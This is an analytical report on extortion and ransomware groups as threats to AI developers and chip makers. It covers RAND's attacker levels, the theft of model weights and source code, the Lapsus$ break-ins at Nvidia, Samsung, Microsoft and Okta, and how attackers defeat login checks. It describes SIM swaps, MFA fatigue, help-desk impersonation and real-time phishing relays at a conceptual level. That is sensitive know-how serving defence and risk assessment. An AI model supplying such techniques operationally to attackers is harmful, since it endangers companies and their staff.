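# Extortion and ransomware groups as threats to AI and chip companies

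## Who the extortion groups are and how they profit from a break-in

Extortion groups are criminals who demand payment for not publishing stolen data, for restoring locked systems, or for both. Many use ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can charge for the key. Most victims are ordinary businesses and public bodies, but since 2021 the groups have also broken into large technology firms, including Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft. By 2026 they had reached chip makers' suppliers and the developers of AI models. Such companies hold things that cost a great deal to make but little to copy. The clearest example is an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

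*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a September 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces the business to 2013, when the gang behind CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. Early ransomware locked single machines, but around 2018 the gangs moved on to whole corporate networks, where one successful attack earns far more. As businesses got better at coping with encryption, gangs began copying the data first so they could also threaten to publish it, a tactic called double extortion. Some groups have since dropped encryption and only steal data. Others choose their method by the victim's sector. They encrypt the systems of a logistics firm, which cannot work without them, but only steal the files of a clinic or law firm and threaten to publish them.

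### The kinds of attacker

Loose crews of young, mostly English-speaking hackers carried out many of the best-known attacks on technology firms. In July 2025 the FBI warned about an online scene called the Com, short for the Community, which it said had thousands of current and recent members, many of them minors. Its hacking wing, which the FBI calls Hacker Com, consists of crews that form for a purpose, take on others and split up when it suits them. Many members mainly want to steal cryptocurrency, but they also compete for status, which depends on their skill and the size of their accounts. CyberScoop considers Scattered Spider, whose victims since 2022 include more than 100 businesses, part of Hacker Com.

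The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) centres on Lapsus$, which had eight to ten known members, mainly in Britain and Brazil. The Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, received no evidence of ties to a state and did not learn of any zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. Lapsus$ and the related groups were good at deceiving employees. They could also be careless about money. In at least one case, attackers boasted of a break-in while they were still copying files, and the company cut them off.

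Ransomware-as-a-service is a more established business. The operators supply the ransomware and a leak site, a website where they name victims, set deadlines and publish stolen files. They typically also run a web portal where affiliates can generate a fresh copy of the ransomware with its own keys, and many add a chat system for the negotiation. The affiliates carry out the attacks and split the ransom with the operators, so the operators may not know who has been attacked in their name. LockBit, a leading service, denied responsibility for an attack on Britain's Royal Mail until it worked out which affiliate had done it. A few groups, such as Conti, kept most of the work in-house and paid their attackers a salary with commission. Russian-speaking criminals run most of the services behind high-profile attacks on Britain, and according to the NCSC and NCA paper's assessment, the Russian state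 mostly just tolerates them.

Crews and affiliates can buy access to a company's network instead of breaking in themselves. The sellers, called initial access brokers, often start with saved passwords and login sessions that malware called infostealers has copied from infected computers. Brokers buy these in bulk, test which ones work, identify the company each one gives access to, and resell the promising ones at a markup.

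Other groups attack through software that many companies share. AI developers in particular build on free packages that outsiders maintain. An attacker can slip malicious code into a popular package, or publish a malicious one under a name that a company's systems will fetch by mistake, and so reach everyone who installs it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier, contractor or software component that it trusts. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked security and AI experts which methods were feasible for attackers of different strength. The experts gave poisoned software packages high feasibility scores for attackers at every level, including amateurs.

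These categories overlap. In the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, American and British hackers worked with a Russian ransomware group, which Krebs on Security describes as the first recorded alliance of its kind. When one party sells the access, another uses it and a third supplies the ransomware, it is often impossible to attribute an incident to a single actor, so a group's name is best treated as a brand.

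### One intrusion from start to finish

An engineer at a hypothetical chip designer with two thousand employees installs a pirated program on a home computer, and an infostealer hidden in the program copies a saved work password. A broker buys the password in a batch, finds that it opens a corporate network, looks up the company's revenue and offers the access for sale. Nobody has yet chosen this company as a target. Most ransomware victims are found this way, by criminals who gather access in bulk and filter it later, because few victims pay and focusing on one target brings in less money for the effort.

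*Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), based on Coveware's casework advising extortion victims, describes a market split between high-volume ransomware services that attack mid-sized companies and costly, targeted intrusions at large enterprises. A leading chip maker or AI developer has to expect both kinds of attack.

The password alone may not give the attacker much access. Many companies require multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a texted code, an approval on a phone or a hardware key. Many also use single sign-on, in which one login, run by an identity provider such as Okta, gives access to many of a company's applications. This makes that login worth more effort to steal. In a SIM swap, the attacker gets the engineer's phone number moved to the attacker's own SIM card and so receives the texted codes. In an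 MFA fatigue attack, the attacker sends the engineer approval requests, sometimes late at night, until the engineer accepts one. In help-desk impersonation, the attacker calls support staff, poses as the engineer and asks them to reset the password or the second factor. An attacker who steals an access token, a digital credential that lets one application read data in another without a new login, can read that data without the password or the second factor.

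Criminals also scan the internet for unpatched devices, and a working exploit usually circulates on criminal forums within a week of the patch. Some groups use zero-days, as Cl0p has in file-transfer products. But phishing and other tricks on staff were again the most common way in during the second quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

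Once inside, the attacker looks for better credentials. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard of cases where administrators' passwords were kept in a spreadsheet and cloud access keys in chat messages. The attacker then moves between machines, maps the network and copies files out, often through ordinary cloud storage so that the traffic looks normal. Coveware's investigators saw movement between machines in 76% of their cases that quarter, and data theft also in 76%. If the attacker encrypts anything, it is the last step, and many companies notice nothing wrong until then.

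The attackers then demand payment, usually with a short deadline. Those using a ransomware service negotiate through the operators' chat system and threaten to publish the stolen data on the leak site. Lapsus$ and similar groups were less orderly. They made some demands in public, and one company received several with different amounts and deadlines. Criminals also often remind victims of the fines they could face under data-protection law. This is a poor reason to pay, since the company may be liable for failing to protect the data even if nobody publishes it.

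A company that pays criminals to delete stolen data has only their promise that they will do it, whereas it could at least test a decryption key. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that the group had kept data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole the records of many companies through Klue, a software supplier. A ransom was reportedly paid, but it then emerged that a separate criminal group still held the victims' names and samples of the data.

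Victims seem to be growing less willing to pay. Only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft without encryption paid in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. In its annual survey, the security company Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims with encrypted data paid. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, who put the rate at 28.8% in 2025, down from 78.9% in 2022. Groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025. The figures differ partly because the methods differ and partly because victims are paying for different things. Theft of source code or chip designs leaves the owner's systems running, so Coveware's 15% is probably the better guide for those cases. Extortion can still be profitable when few victims pay. In the second quarter of 2026, a handful of very large payments raised Coveware's average to about $1.9 million, against a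 median of $150,000. Most of these came from law firms whose confidential files had been taken by a group called Silent Ransom.

If a group is paid, it splits the cryptocurrency into small sums, moves them through several exchanges to make them harder to trace, and converts them into ordinary money. If it isn't paid, it may publish the files, auction them, or use their contents in its next attack.

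### Between amateurs and states

The usual yardstick for attackers on AI companies comes from the US research organisation RAND. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each level describes operations roughly comparable to, or weaker than, the following:

| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
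|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources |
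| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

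RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, fix formatting and add to an appendix. The scale has not changed since. In a study RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the five definitions unchanged.

Well-known criminal groups belong in OC3. The table shows that the budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, so money is not the main thing a top gang lacks. Investigators linked a wallet holding about $95 million to the man who ran Conti, which in principle could fund nine operations at the OC4 ceiling. But he could not buy the protection of the law, access to other people's communications, or a hundred specialists with a year to spend on one target. Spending that long on one target would also suit a gang poorly, because its business depends on quick turnover.

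RAND cautions that the levels on its scale are thresholds on a continuum, and that a level's definition overrides its title where the two disagree. OC3 is especially varied, since RAND groups gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees together because defending against them costs about the same. The levels apply to operations, not groups, so a capable gang counts as OC2 when it runs an untargeted sweep. Lapsus$ is hard to place. It had roughly the headcount of OC3, but some of its members were teenagers rather than experienced professionals. However, it offered insiders at phone companies up to $20,000 a week, twice the OC2 budget for a whole operation.

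RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation using a given method would succeed. Criminals make many attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is higher.

### What there is to steal

RAND concentrates on weights because they are the product of everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the hardware to run it. Frontier models' weights are also large, in the terabytes according to RAND, compared with 190 gigabytes for the source code that Lapsus$ stole from Samsung and released. It is less obvious than their cost suggests that a criminal could make money from weights.

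Source code is easier to move, and it often contains passwords and keys that open other systems. Know-how is even easier to move. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training technique may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, though only a buyer with computing power and engineers can use it. Chip companies hold their own design files and firmware, and often those of customers or partners, so one theft can give a group several companies to threaten.

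Some stolen assets are useful mainly as tools for further attacks. A signing certificate is a digital credential that computers use to recognise software as coming from a particular company. After attackers stole two from Nvidia, criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. Staff records and logins help attackers with their next impersonation. Extortionists like customer data because its theft creates legal duties for the victim and angers its clients. Computing power is the only asset a thief can exploit without a buyer or a ransom. In a few of the cases the Cyber Safety Review Board examined, attackers used it to mine cryptocurrency.

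### How far to trust the evidence

A leak-site listing is weak evidence of a serious break-in, because it shows only that a group has named a company. Naming a famous company benefits the group even if it stole very little, since the listing frightens future victims and impresses affiliates and rivals. Counts of listings can also understate the number of victims, because those who pay do not appear on the site.

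A published sample is better evidence of a theft than a group's claim alone, because outsiders can open the files. It proves that the group has those files, but not how many others it has, how old the files are, or whether they came from the named company or a supplier. They may even come from an earlier theft, since Coveware finds that attackers now often steal the same customer data more than once a year. The strength of the evidence also varies across the Cyber Safety Review Board's list of thefts, which combines press reports, attackers' claims and victims' disclosures. One entry is 37 gigabytes of source code, apparently Microsoft's, that Lapsus$ posted for anyone to download and check. Another is more than 10 petabytes from a telecommunications provider, for which the Board cites only a report by a darknet-monitoring firm.

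A company's confirmation establishes that a break-in happened, but its account of the extent is less reliable because it has regulators, customers and possible lawsuits to consider. If it says it has found no evidence of access to customer data, the reliability of that statement depends on how complete its logs are. Many victims prefer to say nothing. The Board complained of chronic underreporting, and some companies that Lapsus$ was known to have hit declined to take part in the Board's review.

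Court and regulatory filings deserve the most weight because a false statement in one can bring penalties. Among these, a guilty plea or a verdict is stronger evidence than an indictment, which sets out what prosecutors hope to prove. A notice to investors may be accurate but cover very little.

Whether a victim paid is usually the hardest fact to establish, because neither side has much reason to publish it. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but it did not rule out that some victims had paid without telling the police. A cybersecurity company told the Board that some victims had paid.

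## Lapsus$ against Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft and Okta, 2021 to 2022

Lapsus$ was active for little more than a year. People using the name began claiming attacks in posts on criminal forums in June 2021, the group opened a public channel on the messaging service Telegram later that year, and the FBI last observed it operating in September 2022. Some accounts collected by the Cyber Safety Review Board trace it to two older groups, Cyberteam and Recursion Team. Cyberteam was a Portuguese-speaking group that defaced websites and published politicians' private details in Brazil. Recursion Team specialised in SIM swaps and in sending forged police requests to companies that hold customer data.

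In the earliest attacks Microsoft observed, the group emptied individual cryptocurrency accounts. It then turned to phone companies, universities and public bodies in South America. In December 2021 it broke into Brazil's Ministry of Health and disabled the ministry's website, along with systems for the vaccination programme and its digital certificates. The Board lists 50 terabytes of data as stolen and deleted there, including a COVID-19 database, but that figure comes from press and industry reports, not the ministry. Around the New Year the group defaced the website of SIC, a Portuguese television channel, with a ransom note that named no amount. It also demanded $4 million from a telecoms provider by text message.

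Microsoft, which helped some of the victims, described the group's methods in March 2022. Members bought or stole employees' logins, found them in publicly posted code or paid the employees for them. They got past multi-factor authentication with SIM swaps, stolen login sessions or repeated approval requests. They then connected their own computer to the company's network and used a free tool to list every user account and see whose privileges were worth stealing. To get those privileges, they searched the company's internal wikis, code repositories and chat channels for passwords, or exploited unpatched flaws in its software.

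Lapsus$ members often deleted the victim's systems after copying what they wanted. According to Microsoft, this set off the victim's emergency response, and members then joined the crisis calls, where they learned how much the victim knew and sometimes made their demands. The Board's report describes one incident in which Lapsus$ took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched.

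### Nvidia

Nvidia learned of an intrusion on 23 February 2022. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach proprietary data leaked online* (2022), it confirmed that the attacker had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it. It said it had found no evidence of ransomware and expected no disruption to its business. According to Arghire's *Credentials of 71,000 NVIDIA Employees Leaked Following Cyberattack*, the company did not explain how the attacker got in.

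Lapsus$ is the only source for how long the intrusion lasted. The group claimed to have spent a week on Nvidia's servers, gained administrator rights and copied at least a terabyte of data, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. If that is true, the attackers had access for several days before Nvidia noticed.

Lapsus$ first asked Nvidia for an update removing a limiter that slowed its RTX 30-series graphics cards when they were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia had added the limiter in 2021 to deter miners, who had been hoarding the cards during a shortage. In a message reproduced by Sophos, the group wrote that it had decided to help miners and gamers, and that it would leak a folder of hardware files unless Nvidia released the update.

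Lapsus$ was also trying to sell miners a tool that bypassed the limiter. Digital Trends quotes its pitch that a bypass without firmware changes would mean "big money for any miner developer". The Board puts the asking price at $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. Arghire reports the same sum as the price for the stolen data, so the two accounts may describe one offer. The sale conflicted with the threat, because nobody would have needed the tool if Nvidia had given in.

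On 1 March the group expanded its claims, saying it also had the source code of DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics, and information about the upcoming Ada, Hopper and Blackwell chip generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia hackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm, DLSS source code, more*. It then demanded that Nvidia permanently open-source its graphics drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls graphics hardware. Nvidia kept its driver code secret. PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* describes a deadline of that Friday, 4 March. Lapsus$ said it would publish the hardware folder, which it now put at 250 gigabytes, if Nvidia refused.

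The extortion failed. According to the Board, Lapsus$ released about 150 gigabytes in all, or roughly 15% of the terabyte it claimed. That is less than the supposed size of the hardware folder alone, so the group either held back some of the folder or exaggerated. Lapsus$ also tried to present the leak as retaliation, alleging that Nvidia had hacked the group back.

Have I Been Pwned, a public service for checking whether one's details have leaked, lists 71,300 affected accounts in its entry *NVIDIA Data Breach* (2022). The stolen files held email addresses and password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. Criminals cracked many of the hashes by guessing passwords, scrambling each guess in the same way and looking for a match, and then circulated the results. Headlines reported the figure as 71,000 employees, but Nvidia's workforce was then well under half that number, so the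 list must have included former staff or accounts that did not belong to one person.

The theft that most endangered other companies was that of two code-signing certificates from Nvidia. Windows checks for such a certificate before loading a driver, because a malicious driver can switch off security software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to the researcher Bill Demirkapi, whom Arghire quotes. By mid-March, less than a month after the intrusion, criminals were signing malware with them. The Board also describes attackers from the wider set it studied who disabled the security software on a victim's machines by loading malicious drivers signed with certificates stolen from another company, which it does not name. Nvidia could not have prevented this kind of harm by paying once copies of its certificates were in circulation.

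### Samsung and Microsoft

On or shortly before 4 March, Lapsus$ posted 190 gigabytes of Samsung's source code as a torrent, which lets every downloader share the files with others, so nobody can recall them. Samsung confirmed to reporters on 7 March that intruders had taken source code for its Galaxy devices, but not how much. It said they had taken no personal information about customers or employees. How the intruders got in and how long they had access remain unknown, and no ransom demand to Samsung is on record.

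That month, the group also claimed to have the password hashes of LG Electronics' staff and 200 gigabytes of source code from Vodafone, which investigated the claim. It stole source code from T-Mobile as well. Private chats that Krebs on Security obtained show members trying to use their access to a US phone company to take over accounts linked to FBI and Defense Department staff. Extra protections on those accounts stopped them.

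In the week of 22 March, Lapsus$ published 37 gigabytes of source code from more than 250 Microsoft projects. Microsoft confirmed that the group had compromised a single account with limited access and that no customer code or data was involved. Its staff were already investigating the account when the group announced the break-in, and the announcement prompted them to stop the attackers partway through. Microsoft did not disclose how the group had obtained the account or how long it had used it, and did not mention a ransom demand.

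Microsoft added that it does not rely on keeping its code secret, so seeing the code does not raise the risk. This is a reasonable design principle, but it does not protect any passwords or keys left in the code. Microsoft also called the access "limited", but one employee's account was enough to reach the code of 250 projects, and the attackers might have copied more if they had kept quiet.

### Okta

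On 22 March, Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal tools. They came from an intrusion in January, a month before the attack on Nvidia. Okta runs single sign-on for other companies, so an attacker with enough control over its systems could try to enter its customers' applications.

The attackers got to Okta through a contractor. Okta hired some of its customer support engineers from Sykes, a company that the outsourcing firm Sitel had recently bought, and attackers had access to Sitel's systems from 16 to 21 January. Okta's account does not explain how they got in. From Sitel's network, they took remote control of a support engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta. Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left open in a coffee shop. The engineer's tools included SuperUser, an application for handling customers' accounts. Engineers could use it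 to list a customer's users and reset their passwords and second login factors. They could not choose the new passwords, so an attacker would also have needed a user's email account to get into a customer's systems this way.

Okta's security team received an alert at 23:18 UTC on 20 January, when someone in a new location tried to add a password to the engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the approval request, and the attempt failed. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes later and told Sitel, which hired a forensic firm. Sitel sent Okta a summary of the firm's findings on 17 March, without the screenshots. Okta received the full report on 22 March, about nine hours after Lapsus$ published the screenshots.

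The company's public estimates then changed several times:

| When | What Okta told the public |
|---|---|
| 22 March 2022, morning (Pacific time) | The service "has not been breached"; customers need do nothing |
| 22 March, evening | About 2.5% of customers potentially affected |
| Soon afterwards | At most 366 customers |
| April 2022 | Two customers' accounts accessed, during 25 minutes on 21 January |

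In its morning statement, Okta (2022) used "breached" in a narrow sense. Somebody had used a computer that was already logged in, but had not taken over an Okta account by logging in to it. The figure of 366 customers was a deliberate worst case. Okta's staff reviewed more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose account any Sitel engineer had opened in the five days, so the total included all the contractor's ordinary work.

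A second forensic firm, hired by Okta, reduced the number of affected customers to two. According to Okta (2022), the attackers controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes. They opened two customers' accounts in SuperUser and saw some information in Slack and Jira, which Okta used for chat and for tracking support requests. They failed to reset any passwords or second factors. The final figure is probably close to the truth. Okta had an obvious interest in a low number, but it had also given each of the 366 customers the log of what Sitel's engineers had done in their accounts, so they could partly check it.

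The two months of silence are harder to defend. Okta explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that in January it had known only of a failed takeover attempt and had not recognised the risk to its customers. It accepted that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. CyberScoop quotes the original wording, "we made a mistake", but a later version of the page calls it an error. Okta ended its relationship with Sykes and Sitel on 26 March.

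The Board treats the case as a supply-chain attack in three stages, from the contractor to Okta to Okta's customers, and judges that the customers were the real target. The attackers reached the third stage but achieved very little there. The restrictions on support engineers' tools seem to have done more to limit the damage than the speed of anyone's response.

### The Review Board's inquiry

The Board's review is the fullest public study of the group. It came out on 10 August 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023). The Board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals and drew on about 130 public sources. It approached twelve victims, chosen because they had already spoken publicly. Six took part, four declined and two did not reply. The Board could not compel anyone to testify, and it asked Congress for a limited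 power to do so.

The evidence therefore over-represents companies that were willing to talk, which may also be the ones that coped best. One of the main findings is that companies with layered defences and rehearsed response plans either repelled the attackers or recovered quickly. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from half of a small, hand-picked group of victims.

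Security firms also could not agree on which attacks belonged to Lapsus$, so the Board studied a wider class of similar groups and did not try to determine who was behind each attack. Many of its statements about techniques and damage concern this whole class, though a few are about Lapsus$ alone. The estimate that the group had eight to ten members as of April 2022 comes from a single security company. Another estimated that 40 to 60% of the group's break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores companies' user accounts and permissions.

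The Board found that Lapsus$ demanded payments "while rarely following up" and moved quickly to new targets. It was also struck by how little the attacks required. Rob Joyce, then the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity and a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023) that the groups had breached some of the world's best-defended companies with cheap, well-known techniques. On RAND's scale, that would put much of their activity closer to OC2 than OC3, regardless of the victim's size.

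The Board did not give a total for the damage. Victims lost valuable source code and customer data, paid to investigate the attacks and rebuild systems, and some ended contracts with their outsourcing firms. Some attackers also published the personal details of people investigating them and made false emergency calls that sent armed police to the investigators' homes.

### Money, notoriety, amusement or ideology

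Researchers who briefed the Board disagreed about what Lapsus$ wanted. The group said it wanted only money. That fits its early cryptocurrency thefts, the $4 million demand and the price it put on the mining tool, but it fits the attacks on the four large firms less well. An extortionist has to keep stolen files private while the victim decides, because publishing them removes the threat. Yet Microsoft found that Lapsus$ leaked some victims' data without first demanding anything, and its demands to Nvidia about the limiter and the drivers would have brought it no money.

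A wish for attention explains more of this. The group's Telegram channel had tens of thousands of followers, and the group used it to announce attacks, advertise for insiders and hold polls on whom to hit next. At Microsoft, the group lost its access because it announced the break-in early, which makes little sense if it mainly wanted files to sell. But famous victims are also good for an extortion group's business, so the wish for attention is hard to separate completely from the wish for money.

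The attackers seem to have done some things just for amusement. They redirected visitors from one company's website to a pornographic site for a couple of hours, and they deleted files in front of a victim during a call, apparently for the same reason. They also joined crisis calls, but this is weaker evidence of that motive because they learned by listening how much their victims had found out.

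The evidence that Lapsus$ had ideological motives comes mostly from its attack on Brazil's Ministry of Health. The group's chats show radical opposition to the country's pandemic policies, which may explain why it chose the ministry and destroyed records there. The group was also offering to sell miners a bypass for $1 million, which makes it harder to see its demands on Nvidia as a campaign on behalf of miners and gamers. The attacks on Samsung, Microsoft and Okta show no sign of a political purpose.

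The Board could not tell whether different members wanted different things or ran their own operations under the shared name. That is quite likely, given how few people were involved and how inconsistently they behaved. But attention is the best single explanation for the attacks on the large technology firms. This matters to a company that holds something famous, because a thief who mainly wants attention does not need a buyer and cannot be relied on to stay quiet in exchange for money.

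### Arrests, trials and money received

On 24 March 2022, two days after the Okta screenshots appeared, the City of London Police announced seven arrests. Five days later the group said it was "back from vacation", and it soon released 70 gigabytes of source code and other files from the IT company Globant, along with administrators' passwords. Police charged two juveniles on 1 April.

The group then became much quieter, but researchers linked it to attacks in September 2022 on Uber and on Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*. The City of London Police arrested a 17-year-old in Oxfordshire on 22 September, and Brazilian police arrested another suspected member on 19 October. The FBI believes the arrests reduced the group's activity. The Board said only that the timing was noteworthy, and that members might have joined other groups or taken a new name.

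Lanterman (2023) reports that in 2023 a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member of Lapsus$ and had leaked clips of an unreleased game while breaking his bail conditions. According to *The CSRB Lapsus$ Report and Arion Kurtaj's Methods Against Rockstar*, an anonymous web page that cites BBC News, the 18-year-old, Arion Kurtaj, was on bail over the attacks on Nvidia and the British telecoms group BT/EE when he broke into Rockstar. Police had taken his laptop, so he used a hotel television, an Amazon Fire TV Stick and a smartphone. The page also says that doctors had judged Kurtaj unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, not whether he had criminal intent. In December 2023 the judge ordered that he be held in a secure hospital indefinitely. The jury also convicted a 17-year-old, who received a supervised youth sentence.

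The group's income remains unclear after the proceedings. There is no public evidence that Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft or Okta paid anything. The Board heard conflicting accounts of whether any other victim had paid, and the FBI knew of no sales of stolen data by Lapsus$. Nobody has established whether anyone bought the mining tool. The clearest gains are the cryptocurrency that members took from individual accounts, but there is no reliable total. Some of the attackers the Board studied spent stolen or extorted cryptocurrency on access to their next victims' networks.

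## How attackers get past login checks: Twilio, Cloudflare, Cisco and Uber, 2022

Lapsus$ and the groups around it mostly got into large companies by logging in with a working password, which left only a second check to get past. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that a few exploited known software flaws.

A login check tests something such as control of a phone number, because it cannot directly confirm who somebody is. The company assumes that only the right person could pass. Most of the attacks below exploit that assumption while the check works as designed.

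### What each check takes for granted

A texted code shows only that someone can receive messages sent to a particular number, but the company treats it as proof that the employee is holding the phone. The phone carrier decides which SIM card a number belongs to, and it routinely moves numbers to new cards for customers who change phones. A SIM swap gets past the carrier's checks on these moves. Lapsus$ collected a victim's name, number and account details, took over the login of an employee or contractor at the carrier, and used the carrier's own customer-management software to move the number to a new card. It could then get into the victim's online accounts by resetting the passwords, because the reset link or code also went to the phone. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the earliest charges in the London trial of two Lapsus$ members concerned a spree of SIM swaps in 2021 against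 customers of EE, BT's mobile network.

Carriers also assume that staff with permission to move a number will do so only for its owner. The Board heard of shop employees who did SIM swaps for as little as $500 to $1,000. Many of these jobs pay badly, and carriers do little vetting for them. Lapsus$'s offer of up to $20,000 a week was only an advertisement, so the smaller sums are probably a better guide to the usual price. Paid insiders at the targeted companies also sometimes approved the attackers' login requests, which made the second factor of little use.

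Attackers also get customer data by forging emergency data requests. US law allows service providers to give customer data to the authorities immediately when somebody's life is in danger. The provider's staff have to decide quickly whether a request is real, and they have no standard way to verify it. An official email address and a police crest can be enough to convince them, but an attacker who has broken into a government email account can send requests from an official address too. Researchers told the Board that they were tracking at least 112 internet domains, some belonging to police forces, from which attackers had sent forged requests. The data helps an attacker pose as a customer to a phone carrier, or take over somebody's personal accounts and blackmail them. The Board suggested that providers consider standard digital signatures for genuine requests.

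Approval requests rely on employees to accept only the logins they started, but a simple request can look the same whoever typed the password. Refusing one request also does not prevent the next, so an MFA fatigue attack succeeds if the employee accepts just once. In a few of the Board's cases, the attacker also messaged the employee, posing as the help desk, and encouraged them to accept.

Help-desk staff have to restore access for employees who cannot log in, so they need another way to verify callers. Many use security questions, assuming that only the employee knows the answers. Attackers find the answers beforehand and study employees' public profiles and the company's structure so that they sound like insiders. If they persuade support staff to replace the second factor, the strength of the old one no longer matters. The best-known example is the 2023 call to MGM Resorts' help desk.

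Short-lived codes worked well against older fake login pages, which collected passwords for later use, because a code would expire before the thief tried to use it. In the summer of 2022, attackers sent staff at many companies to fake pages that removed this delay. Cloudflare (2022) analysed one of these pages and found that it immediately sent each password to the attacker through Telegram, then asked for a code. Presumably the attacker typed the password into the real login page, waited for the employee to enter the resulting code on the fake one, and used it within seconds. Some other pages also copied the login session, so the attacker did not have to log in separately.

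### The same trick at Twilio and Cloudflare

Twilio sells software that other companies use to send text messages, including login codes. Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects websites. In July 2022, attackers texted employees of both companies links to fake Okta login pages.

At about 22:50 UTC on 20 July, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received the messages in under a minute, on work and personal phones. Some employees' relatives received them too. The attacker had registered the fake page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring of lookalike addresses to detect it. Employees started reporting the texts almost at once. By 22:52 the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the page, and at 23:26 the hosting provider took it down. Three employees had already entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in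 with the stolen passwords but failed because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application.

Cloudflare's keys follow a standard called FIDO2. When an employee registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret that works only for that site's address. At each login, the site sends a fresh challenge, the browser supplies the address it is connected to, and the key signs the challenge with the secret for that address. A fake page has a different address, so the key produces nothing that the real site would accept, even if the employee doesn't notice that the page is fake.

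In mid-July, attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former Twilio employees. They posed as the IT department and warned that a password had expired or a schedule had changed. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to get into internal administrative tools and look at customers' data. Twilio discovered the breach on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. Its count of affected customers rose from about 125 on 10 August to 163 two weeks later and 209 in October, out of more than 270,000. The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 of the roughly 75 million users of Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, and registered additional devices to those accounts.

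Less than 0.1% of Twilio's customers were affected, but some of them relied on Twilio for their own security. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* describes the effect on Okta, which used Twilio as one of two services for texting login codes to its customers' users. On 8 August, Okta learned that the attackers had accessed data relevant to it, and it began sending the codes through another provider.

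Someone had already broken into Twilio on 29 June by persuading an employee over the phone to give up their credentials, and had looked at some customers' contact details. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours and later concluded that the same attackers were probably behind both breaches.

Cloudflare's logs recorded attempts with the correct password that failed at the second factor, which is strong evidence that the security keys themselves kept the attacker out of those three accounts. The case also suggests that training is not enough. Cloudflare teaches all its employees to report anything suspicious, yet up to 4% of those who received the texts gave away their passwords. If the company had used codes instead of keys, one such employee would have been enough to let the attacker in.

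The comparison with Cloudflare is weaker evidence that Twilio was breached because it lacked security keys. Twilio did not disclose which second factor its employees used, or how many of them entered their credentials. The second factor was probably one that the attackers could relay, because researchers found that the same campaign collected one-time codes elsewhere, and Twilio issued FIDO2 keys to all employees afterwards. But the companies differed in other ways too. Cloudflare's security team knew about the texts within minutes, while Twilio discovered the intrusion about three weeks after the texts went out.

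A single attack also cannot show how often keys fail. Cloudflare said that neither it nor Google had seen a successful phishing attack since they introduced keys, which is a longer record than one evening, but it comes from the companies themselves. The fake page at Cloudflare was also set up to download a program for controlling the employee's computer remotely, but no employee got that far. Cloudflare said its security software would have stopped the installation, but the attack did not test this. The company sells some of the products it praised in its report, so its claims about them deserve more caution than its account of the keys, which other manufacturers make.

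### Repeated approval requests at Cisco and Uber

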